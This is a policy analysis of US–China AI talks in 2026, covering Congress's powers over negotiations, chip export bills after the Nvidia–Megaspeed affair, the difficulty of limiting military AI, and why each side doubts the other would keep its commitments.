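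Opposition to chip sales is much stronger than opposition to talks, and it comes from both parties. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that "if advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, complains about smuggling and about Chinese companies that use American chips remotely. Neither man called for an end to the AI dialogue in those remarks. Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, came closer to criticising diplomacy when he accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls", but he objected to what Trump might concede, not to the talks themselves.

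Belief in a race could still limit what the talks achieve. Scott told the same hearing that there would be a winner in the contest to control machine intelligence, and Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, found bipartisan support at a June hearing for keeping the American lead. A senator with that view can easily accept an emergency line to Beijing but would find a mutual pause much harder, because it would mean deliberately giving up ground.

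Both parties are divided over whether to limit American AI companies. In 2025 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, backed a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. In 2024 the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. On the other side, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models in 2025. Warren told the December hearing that she would fight in the next Congress to rein in "unlimited development" of AI.

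That domestic argument matters to the talks because a promise to test every frontier model would need support from many of the same members, some of whom would vote against it for reasons unrelated to China.

### What Congress can do to a negotiation

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all of them vote. Democrats will hold at least 54 seats from January 2027, so even if they voted together they would need up to 13 Republicans. The Senate has approved difficult agreements with a rival before, such as the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, which passed by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but no American company had a product at stake in that treaty.

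Congress can also write export controls into law. The Commerce Department currently sets most chip export rules and can loosen them without a vote in Congress, so a president can at least hint at concessions. If Congress made a control mandatory, the president could not trade it away unless the law contained a waiver. Enforcement would still depend on the administration, as the Texas Republican Michael McCaul acknowledged in a television discussion recorded on 3 December and summarised by ChinaTechNews (2026).

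Hearings and investigations can make a concession embarrassing and can force companies to keep documents and executives to answer questions, but they don't change rules by themselves. Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican in the same discussion, thought the House had used this power badly. He said the administration had withheld information for two years and that House leaders had let only a few members join their questioning of Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

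Congress also controls spending, which is its most direct way to stop officials from meeting. It can bar an agency from spending any money on contact with another government, even if the president wants the contact.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress can use spending laws to restrict an agency's dealings with China, as it did with NASA in April 2011. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause that barred the agency from using the law's funds to plan or carry out any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also could not host official Chinese visitors at its sites.

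The clause expires with the spending law that contains it, but Congress has kept renewing it, and it is still in force more than a decade after Wolf left office. Renewal is politically easy because supporters only have to copy the previous year's text, while anyone who wants to remove it has to argue in public for working with China.

Later versions of the Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's cooperation with China, allow exceptions. NASA must consult the FBI, certify that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China, and notify Congress 30 days in advance. NASA used this procedure to exchange data with China about China's 2019 landing on the far side of the Moon. However, the 30-day notice requirement would make the exception of little use in an emergency.

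Agencies also tend to apply restrictions like the Wolf Amendment more broadly than Congress wrote them. In 2013, organisers of a conference at a NASA research centre turned away Chinese scientists. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the amendment, had to point out that it covered only bilateral dealings, and NASA reversed the decision.

The Wolf Amendment also covers the White House science office, which Michael Kratsios now leads. This caused a constitutional dispute almost at once. In May 2011, Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, took part in talks with Chinese officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not stop the president from choosing who conducts diplomacy. Congress then cut the science office's budget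 by about a third. The legal question remained open, but other officials could see that testing it might lead Congress to cut their budgets too.

Congress could apply the same method to AI with very little drafting. The annual bill that funds NASA and the science office also funds the Commerce Department, including CAISI. Adding CAISI to the list of restricted bodies would stop its testers from dealing with their Chinese counterparts unless they obtained an exception. Bessent could continue talks because a different bill funds the Treasury, but he would not have the government's best AI experts with him.

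### Treaties and executive agreements

Presidents make most international agreements without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A president can bind the United States under international law through an executive agreement, using either the president's own authority or a power that Congress has already granted. A political commitment, like the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, requires even less legal authority.

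A president can quickly make an international agreement without a Senate vote, but a successor can easily leave it. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask how long an AI agreement with Trump would last after he leaves office, and American officials could ask the same about any promise that depends on Xi.

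Senate approval doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. In 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union banning intermediate-range missiles, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019 without another Senate vote. The advantage of Senate approval is mostly political, because the next president is more likely to keep an agreement if a large part of the opposing party voted for it.

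For AI, an ordinary law might be the more useful step. A lasting duty on companies would probably need one anyway, and a later president could not repeal it without Congress. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the new Democratic majority would need at least six Republicans, fewer than half as many as for a treaty.

### Nvidia and the chip bills

In late 2026 Congress focused much more on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, than on the dialogue. The controversy over Nvidia concerns both sales the US government allowed and chips that may have reached China illegally.

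The Trump administration loosened some export controls and in May 2026 licensed sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's older processors. Few Chinese customers wanted it. Roll Call reports that these sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter.

The US government suspects that Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, helped China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). US authorities also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime head, had an undisclosed relationship with her. As of 1 December, public records established neither the espionage claim nor any illegal diversion of chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026).

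Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Congress in a written statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). In an 11-hour closed House interview on 1 December, he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. He said the company had not known, and a Republican senator has demanded Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The House committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" (PBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*). Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, saw "willful blindness" in the testimony (CBS News, 2026, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*).

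The affair strengthened support for four bills that lawmakers were already promoting.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where advanced chips are | A House committee approved a version 42–0 in March; Republicans agreed to put Cotton's version in the Senate defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment bound for China | Republicans agreed to put it in the Senate defence bill |
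| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over chip exports | Not yet law; supporters pressed for a vote in November |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help Commerce stop Chinese firms from renting restricted chips abroad | Not yet law; supporters pressed for a vote in November |

Party matters little on this issue. The Match Act's sponsors include Republicans Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho, and Democrats Andy Kim of New Jersey and Chuck Schumer.

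Supporters hope to pass the chip measures as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. The House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). That version also contained a disputed measure on voter registration (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). The Senate put off its bill until after the elections. An unrelated dispute could therefore delay or defeat the chip measures, even if they are popular.

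The administration was cool towards the proposed curbs on AI chips. "We have all the rules we need. We just need them enforced," Bessent said on 15 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). On 3 December The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval before acting. Chip measures have failed at this stage before. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, out of the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

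### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) cites an early estimate that they will have at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 in the House.

The result should put supporters of AI talks in charge of important committees. Meeks is the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, Cantwell on Senate Commerce, and Warren on Senate Banking, which oversees export controls. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, already calls her "Chairman Elizabeth Warren", according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. He expects her and several Republicans to keep pressing over Nvidia even if Trump persuades other Republicans to drop the matter.

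The defeat also made some Republicans more willing to challenge the president. ChinaTechNews reports that Don Bacon of Nebraska called it the party's worst election since Watergate and said Republicans had lost heavily because they acted as a "rubber stamp". He wants to know who approved the chip sales. McCaul expects the crisis to help export control bills.

Trump can still stop most of what the Democrats want. He has promised to use his veto against their agenda, according to *Democrats win US Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters' frustration* (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, so with everyone present the Democrats would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. They might get that many for chip controls, where a veto-proof majority is possible according to Talking Points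 Memo. They seem unlikely to get them for a law limiting American developers.

This may complicate the talks in 2027. The new majority contains more supporters of an AI agreement than the old one did, but the measures it can pass most easily are the chip restrictions that China resents most.

### Lobbying and public opinion

Most of the AI and chip industry opposes the export bills, though Roll Call reported that Anthropic was the notable exception among AI developers. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a September letter asking congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the defence package. The signatories argued that even an impression of growing government control would make foreign customers distrust American technology. The Dutch government objected to the Match Act on behalf of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines.

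AI companies and investors also spend heavily on the fight over domestic regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards and strong chip controls. This money could affect what American negotiators can offer China, though none of it directly targets the dialogue, because members of Congress who owe their seats to these groups may later have to vote on compulsory testing.

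Public opinion seems to allow more cooperation than congressional speeches suggest. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2025 survey, 53 percent of Americans preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China over actively limiting its power. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

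Neither of those questions was about an AI agreement with China, so combining the two majorities doesn't show how the public would view one. Someone might want strict rules for American companies and still distrust any Chinese promise to match them. Opinion would probably also depend on the agreement's terms, since the public would have to accept much less for a warning line than for a pause or an inspection.

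### Has Congress blocked an AI agreement?

No president has sent Congress an AI agreement with China, so Congress has had nothing to reject. It also played no visible part in the end of the Geneva channel or the slow start of the new dialogue.

There is better evidence that Congress narrows what presidents attempt. After Republicans objected in 2023, the Biden administration let the science agreement with China lapse for several months. It renewed the agreement in December 2024, but only for basic research, excluding critical technologies such as AI. Officials had security concerns of their own, so the change can't be attributed to Congress alone. Still, the narrower agreement would be harder for critics to attack.

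Chip controls are a less certain example. American officials kept them out of the AI talks in both 2024 and 2026, and pressure from Congress may explain why. But both administrations said the controls protected national security, and they may have believed it. Still, the White House was sensitive to accusations of weakness. When Schumer made one on the eve of the September summit, a spokesperson replied that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

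The talks have some support among security-minded former officials. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that dialogue would show Americans where China was going with AI and where it was vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Her argument could win over a sceptical Republican because it doesn't require trusting China. It might also make Chinese officials more guarded, because she spoke openly about learning how to exploit those vulnerabilities.

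Engagement has some support in Congress, but not much. The two September letters had 46 signatories, all Democrats. Only 17 were senators, and a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. Trump can share testing methods or set up the incident channel without a vote. A lasting promise about what American companies will build or release would depend much more on support in Congress, but neither Trump nor Congress has yet put one forward for a vote.

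## Why is military AI so hard to bring into the talks?

The officials who run the AI talks can't make commitments for either country's armed forces, and neither military has shown much interest in limits that would change how it plans to fight. The clearest exception is the understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, under which both countries would continue their existing practice.

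### Who can speak for the Chinese military?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party. It answers to the Central Military Commission, a small body that Xi chairs, while He Lifeng and the civilian ministries work under the State Council, China's cabinet. China's defence ministry mostly handles diplomacy and publicity and commands no troops. He Lifeng could not order the PLA to keep humans in charge of its drones, even if he promised that it would, and he might not know how the PLA uses AI.

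Only Xi has authority over both the PLA and the ministries, and the Central Military Commission, which he chairs, has been in turmoil. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the commission's senior vice-chairman and its chief of staff, which left Xi and one general on a body that had begun with seven members. During a purge, officers have little reason to suggest ways of working with the US military, though outsiders can only guess at the purge's effect on AI policy.

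The American chain of command is simpler, since the defence secretary and Bessent sit in the same cabinet and answer to the same president. But the Treasury can't direct the Pentagon either.

Neither government has publicly named a military officer or defence official as a participant in the AI talks. The lists of agencies that went to Geneva in 2024 include no military body from either side, and public accounts of the 2026 talks name trade officials. Officers may have attended without publicity, though the trade format makes that less likely. After the Beijing summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* described the new Board of Trade as a place to bargain over "non-sensitive goods", with AI and military technology left "outside the room". AI now has its own dialogue, run by the same trade officials, but military technology does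 not.

The two militaries talk through separate channels. The White House's Lima readout lists defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea, and contacts between regional commanders. Another channel, a working group on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, but neither government's account of the meeting mentions AI. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, the deputy head of a regional bureau in the PLA's international office, to discuss how to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Chen Xi, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, said the aim was to carry out what the presidents had agreed and to avoid misjudgements.

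From 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, officers from both countries met in Shanghai to discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026), which doesn't mention AI. The results of the September summit also show AI being handled separately from military talks. CBS News listed the AI incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications as separate items, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the militaries would sign their own memorandum as soon as possible.

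The Shanghai talks may still be the best model for military AI. The officers reviewed rules, first agreed in 2014, for how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed similar rules for autonomous systems, based on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Rules for how an uncrewed boat behaves near a foreign warship would give away few secrets, because the warship's crew can already see how the boat behaves. There is no public sign that the US and Chinese militaries have taken up the idea.

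### What did Biden and Xi agree in Lima?

According to the White House readout, the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that both countries should carefully consider the risks of military AI and develop the technology in "a prudent and responsible manner".

Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* sets China's main readout beside the American one. The Chinese readout includes the nuclear point but leaves out the point about military AI in general. The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirmed both points in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both governments have therefore put the same two points in writing, which is more than they have done for Shenzhen.

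The nuclear point covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that might detect an incoming missile, rank targets or advise a president who has a few minutes to decide. The point about military AI is broad enough to fit almost any policy. Its wording is close to that of a position paper China sent to the United Nations in 2021, which asked countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The Lima text does not include the part about military advantage, which the United States could hardly have accepted.

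Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that reaching even this much took more than a year. He says Chinese officials were inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so if China agreed, it would visibly differ from its closest partner.

China's position seems to have changed late. In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that called for human control over nuclear use. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan what had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), and he told reporters to ask the Chinese why. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a possible sign of reluctance in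 the Chinese readout, which puts the nuclear point at the very end of the main text, though this is thin evidence. China may have preferred an agreement between two presidents to a text that American allies had written in Seoul.

### Why was the nuclear statement possible?

The agreement to keep nuclear decisions under human control required little of either country. The Pentagon had already said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that a human would stay "in the loop" for decisions to start or end nuclear use. China had not published as specific a commitment, but the party has always kept tight control over its nuclear weapons and was unlikely to hand that control to software. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing over such control, and called human control a "straightforward proposition".

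The Lima statement also left both militaries free to use AI where they expected it to help. A few weeks earlier, General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, had said that AI would improve the information behind nuclear decisions but must never make those decisions. The statement is compatible with everything he described.

The agreement also didn't require either country to admit inspectors. The closest precedent is from 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would no longer aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side could verify this, and either could have quickly reversed the change.

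Sullivan defended the modest result as a way to agree on "basic principles, and build from there". This approach was closer to the Chinese way of negotiating than to the plan American officials had taken to Geneva. But the two governments did not build on the agreement. Within days, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Sullivan admitted that he had no assurance the next administration would carry the agreement forward.

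McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability for which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. If he is right, the Lima agreement is little guide to the chances of a deal on drones or cyberattacks.

### What would the Shenzhen understanding require?

The evidence so far for the Shenzhen understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions is Bessent's television interview, in which he also said that competition between the two countries would not affect it, AsiaOne reported. If the understanding were in writing, it would be good evidence against McGuire's view.

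As of early December, neither government had published a text confirming the understanding. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Suppose the two governments signed a statement like Bessent's, that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. A commander then sends two hundred drones towards a group of ships, programmed to attack any warship they recognise. The software chooses the targets and divides them among the drones, which then strike. The commander has kept the agreement because a human launched the operation, even though no person chose any of the targets. If the agreement instead required a human to be involved in each strike, the same attack would break it repeatedly.

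"Major" is just as hard to define. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. Firing one may seem like a minor defensive action, but shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake could start a war. A cyberattack that shuts down a power grid might involve no weapons in the ordinary sense, but it could harm far more people. Negotiators could define "major" by the number of likely deaths, the type of weapon, the target or the risk of escalation, and each definition would cover different cases.

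The human could also be involved in several ways:

- approving every target;
- watching the system, with time to stop it;
- setting the rules beforehand and then leaving the system to follow them.

Both governments' existing policies can be interpreted loosely. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each shot. China told UN weapons talks in 2018 that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other features, nobody can stop it once it has started. That definition excludes a drone that someone can still switch off.

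Both countries could interpret Bessent's sentence loosely enough to adopt it and change nothing, but a strict interpretation would limit both militaries more than any promise either had made about AI. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, which would make a drone that needs permission for every target useless. Trump and Xi may have left the understanding unwritten for this reason, or Bessent may have made a friendly exchange sound firmer than it was.

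### How do Chinese strategists see arms control?

McGuire, who worked on arms control with Russia before he worked on AI and China, reports that leading PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. The English word sounds more hostile than the Chinese *douzheng* (斗争) often does. The party uses *douzheng* for its campaign against corruption, and Xi has repeated Mao's saying that unity sought through struggle survives. A strategist who calls arms control *douzheng* may therefore expect an agreement, but only after hard bargaining with an opponent who is trying to win.

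Chinese official sources are more polite but support much of McGuire's account. In the Lima readout, Xi says that neither country should suppress the other from a "position of strength" or deny it development to stay ahead. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in 2020, when he said China would happily join talks with the United States and Russia if the Americans first cut their arsenal to China's level, which he knew they would not do. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control still puts the main duty to disarm on the countries with the largest arsenals.

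Chinese diplomats also resist American calls to disclose how many nuclear weapons China has. A small nuclear force survives partly because an enemy doesn't know where all of it is, so an exact count helps the stronger side plan an attack. In the Chinese view, countries should therefore be open about their intentions first. This argument was easier to accept when China's arsenal was small. The Pentagon estimated that China had warheads numbering in the low 200s in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024.

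The same reasoning applies to military AI. If the PLA believes it is behind, a limit on what its systems may do could make the American lead permanent, and showing the Americans how those systems work could expose the systems' weaknesses. But China may not be the weaker side in every kind of military AI. It makes most of the world's commercial drones, for example, and could probably build military ones in numbers the United States would struggle to match. A limit on drone swarms might therefore hurt China more than the United States, because it would restrict an area where China may be stronger.

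China has accepted limits when the same rules applied to everyone. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors into Chinese factories, and it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, shortly after finishing its own tests. These cases suggest that Chinese leaders don't reject arms control on principle, and that China is most willing to sign when it already has what it needs.

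McGuire adds a historical explanation. American and Soviet leaders reached their first real nuclear agreements only after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them, and he says China has had no comparable experience. That is debatable, because in 1969 Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack enough to leave Beijing. But the danger passed without an arms control agreement, so they may have learned more about the danger of weakness than about the value of negotiation.

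Since May 2026 both governments have described their relationship as one of "strategic stability", a phrase that could easily mislead the two militaries. American arms control experts normally use it to mean that neither side would gain by striking first. China uses it to cover politics and economics as much as the military balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

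### Is the United States any more willing?

American officials planned to complain about China's military AI in Geneva, but there is no public sign that they offered to limit their own, and they have strong military reasons not to. In a war over Taiwan, China would have more ships and missiles nearby, and the Pentagon hopes to partly offset this with cheap autonomous drones. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands within two years.

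The administration has also resisted limits from American companies. Its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 arose partly because the company would not allow its models to control fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier setting the rules, but it would presumably be even less willing to accept limits from a foreign rival.

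Both countries' records on international declarations fit this reluctance. None of the texts below is legally binding.

| Declaration on military AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration on responsible military use, 2023 | Wrote it; more than 50 countries joined | Did not join |
| Seoul blueprint for action, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
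| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China endorsed the vaguest of these texts and stayed out of those that the United States and its allies shaped. The United States then stopped supporting the process too. In 2024 the two countries sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, but both resolutions covered only non-military AI.

Private experts have got further into the subject. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, even when relations between the two countries were very bad. R. David Edelman, one of its American members, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that governments can disown whatever it produces. Such a group could work out what "human involved" should mean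 for a drone swarm without committing either government.

People with command over troops would have to turn such a definition into military orders. On 13 November a reporter asked Chen about rumours that the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China. He didn't confirm a visit, but said the two defence establishments were coordinating on talks at various levels.

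## Why does each side doubt that the other would keep its word?

Even an exact rule about drones or AI models would be of little use to a government that expected the other side to break it. Both governments have examples to justify that expectation, though the examples support narrower conclusions than politicians tend to draw.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said at an event hosted by the sanctions-risk research company Kharon that "there's not a tradition of integrity and keeping commitments in the Chinese Communist Party." Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century left Chinese officials wary of deals that might lock China into second-tier status.

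### What happened to the 2015 promise on hacking?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, which American officials regarded as legitimate.

This agreement was far more substantive than any the two countries have reached on AI. It named a forbidden act and, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), came with a ministerial dialogue twice a year, a hotline, and a list of participating agencies. Its weak point was the word "intent". Segal and Laskai, in *A New Old Threat*, point out that a government could claim that hacking a defence contractor, or a maker of technology with both civilian and military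 uses, was a matter of national security.

Xi had a strong reason to agree. The US Justice Department had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and news reports in the summer of 2015 suggested that Obama was ready to impose sanctions. Sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington, so Beijing sent one of the party's most senior officials to negotiate, according to Segal's *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022).

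The best public measurement of what followed is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for its interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number of break-ins active in a given month fell from about sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit, and 13 of the groups broke into company networks after the summit. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected.

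One explanation for the fall is that Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. John Carlin, who oversaw the Justice Department's work on economic espionage, credited the 2014 indictments, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. The hackers may also have become better at hiding, or moved on to other victims. Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, according to figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The timing suggests that American pressure and Xi's reorganisation mattered more than the promise itself, although the promise was partly a product of that pressure.

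By 2018 commercial hacking had returned. That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to Reuters' *China violating anti-hacking agreement*. CyberScoop reported in 2016 that China's foreign ministry had said it opposed commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms".

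Segal offers two explanations for the return of commercial spying. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the spying from the military to the more skilled Ministry of State Security. Or it may have mostly kept its promise until American tariffs and investment restrictions left it little to gain by keeping it. The break-ins FireEye saw in 2015 and 2016 count somewhat against the second explanation but don't rule it out. If the second explanation is right, an AI agreement could also fail because of a dispute over something else.

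### Did China break its trade promises?

The American complaint about China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 is older and broader. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) must report to Congress every year on whether China is keeping its commitments, as it did in its *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026). Yet in an earlier report the office attributed the "vast majority" of the harm to China's state-led economy, not to its periodic breaches of WTO rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. Much of the complaint, then, is that China did not become the market economy Americans had expected. China promised to let market forces set prices, but it never plainly agreed to give up its economic model.

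China has a better record when another country takes it to the WTO and wins. By October 2021 it had faced complaints on 34 separate matters, 27 of which were finished. In nearly all of those it changed the policy or settled, and its one major failure concerned film imports. But it often did only the minimum and acted slowly. A case about charges on car parts lasted about three and a half years, during which the charges protected China's car industry as it grew. After China removed its export limits on rare earths, the United States and the European Union had to bring new complaints about similar limits on other raw materials.

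CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* calls China's WTO compliance "mixed". The China Story's *China and the Multilateral Trading System* compares it favourably with the American record, noting that the EU won the right to retaliate against $4 billion of trade over illegal US subsidies to Boeing.

In a 2020 trade deal, China promised to buy specific amounts of American goods and services, but it bought 57 percent of them, according to an estimate in KERO's *US says China is backing away from free-trade commitments*. The pandemic began just as the deal took effect, which excuses some of the shortfall. Still, China fell far short of a promise that was as easy to check as the farm purchases it agreed to in May 2026.

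### Why does China suspend talks over Taiwan?

In May 2014 China cancelled a military dialogue with the United States on cyber issues because the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. In August 2022 it stopped climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Those talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control, which had been held only once, over American arms sales to Taiwan.

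American diplomats cite the climate suspension as proof that China manipulates dialogue for political gain. None of these suspensions broke a promise to limit anything, so they are poor evidence that China would cheat on an AI agreement. They more strongly suggest that China treats meetings as a favour it can withdraw, which is a serious problem for any channel meant for emergencies. Still, Xi agreed to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months after his government suspended the nuclear talks, so a suspension doesn't mean that China will refuse everything.

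Chinese officials would say that the Americans broke their word first. In a 1982 communiqué, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan. American officials reply that the reduction always depended on China's commitment to a peaceful solution.

### What is the Chinese case against the United States?

The 2015 list of outcomes also contains American promises. The United States repeated a commitment to "encourage and facilitate" exports of commercial high technology to civilian users in China, and both governments agreed to confine their security reviews of foreign investment to genuine security concerns. Washington has since restricted both technology exports and Chinese investment. It says the restrictions protect national security, a reason the 2015 wording allows. China could defend some of its hacking in much the same way.

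American withdrawals from agreements are easier to prove. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran should worry a Chinese negotiator most, because China helped negotiate it and international inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 anyway and restored sanctions that also threatened Chinese companies trading with Iran. Better inspections could not have saved the deal, because Trump objected to its terms.

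The United States has also left the treaty limiting missile defences, under George W. Bush in 2002, the Paris climate agreement, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Leaving an agreement is different from violating it, and both missile treaties allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. In leaving the intermediate-range treaty, the United States accused Russia of violating it and complained that China was free to build the banned missiles. But even a lawful withdrawal hurts a country that has already given something up under the agreement.

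China also has reason to doubt that outside judges could make Washington keep a promise. The United States has long maintained, and USTR has restated, that WTO panels may not rule on its national security measures. Since Washington treats advanced AI as a security matter, Chinese officials can expect it to claim the same exemption from outside review under an AI agreement.

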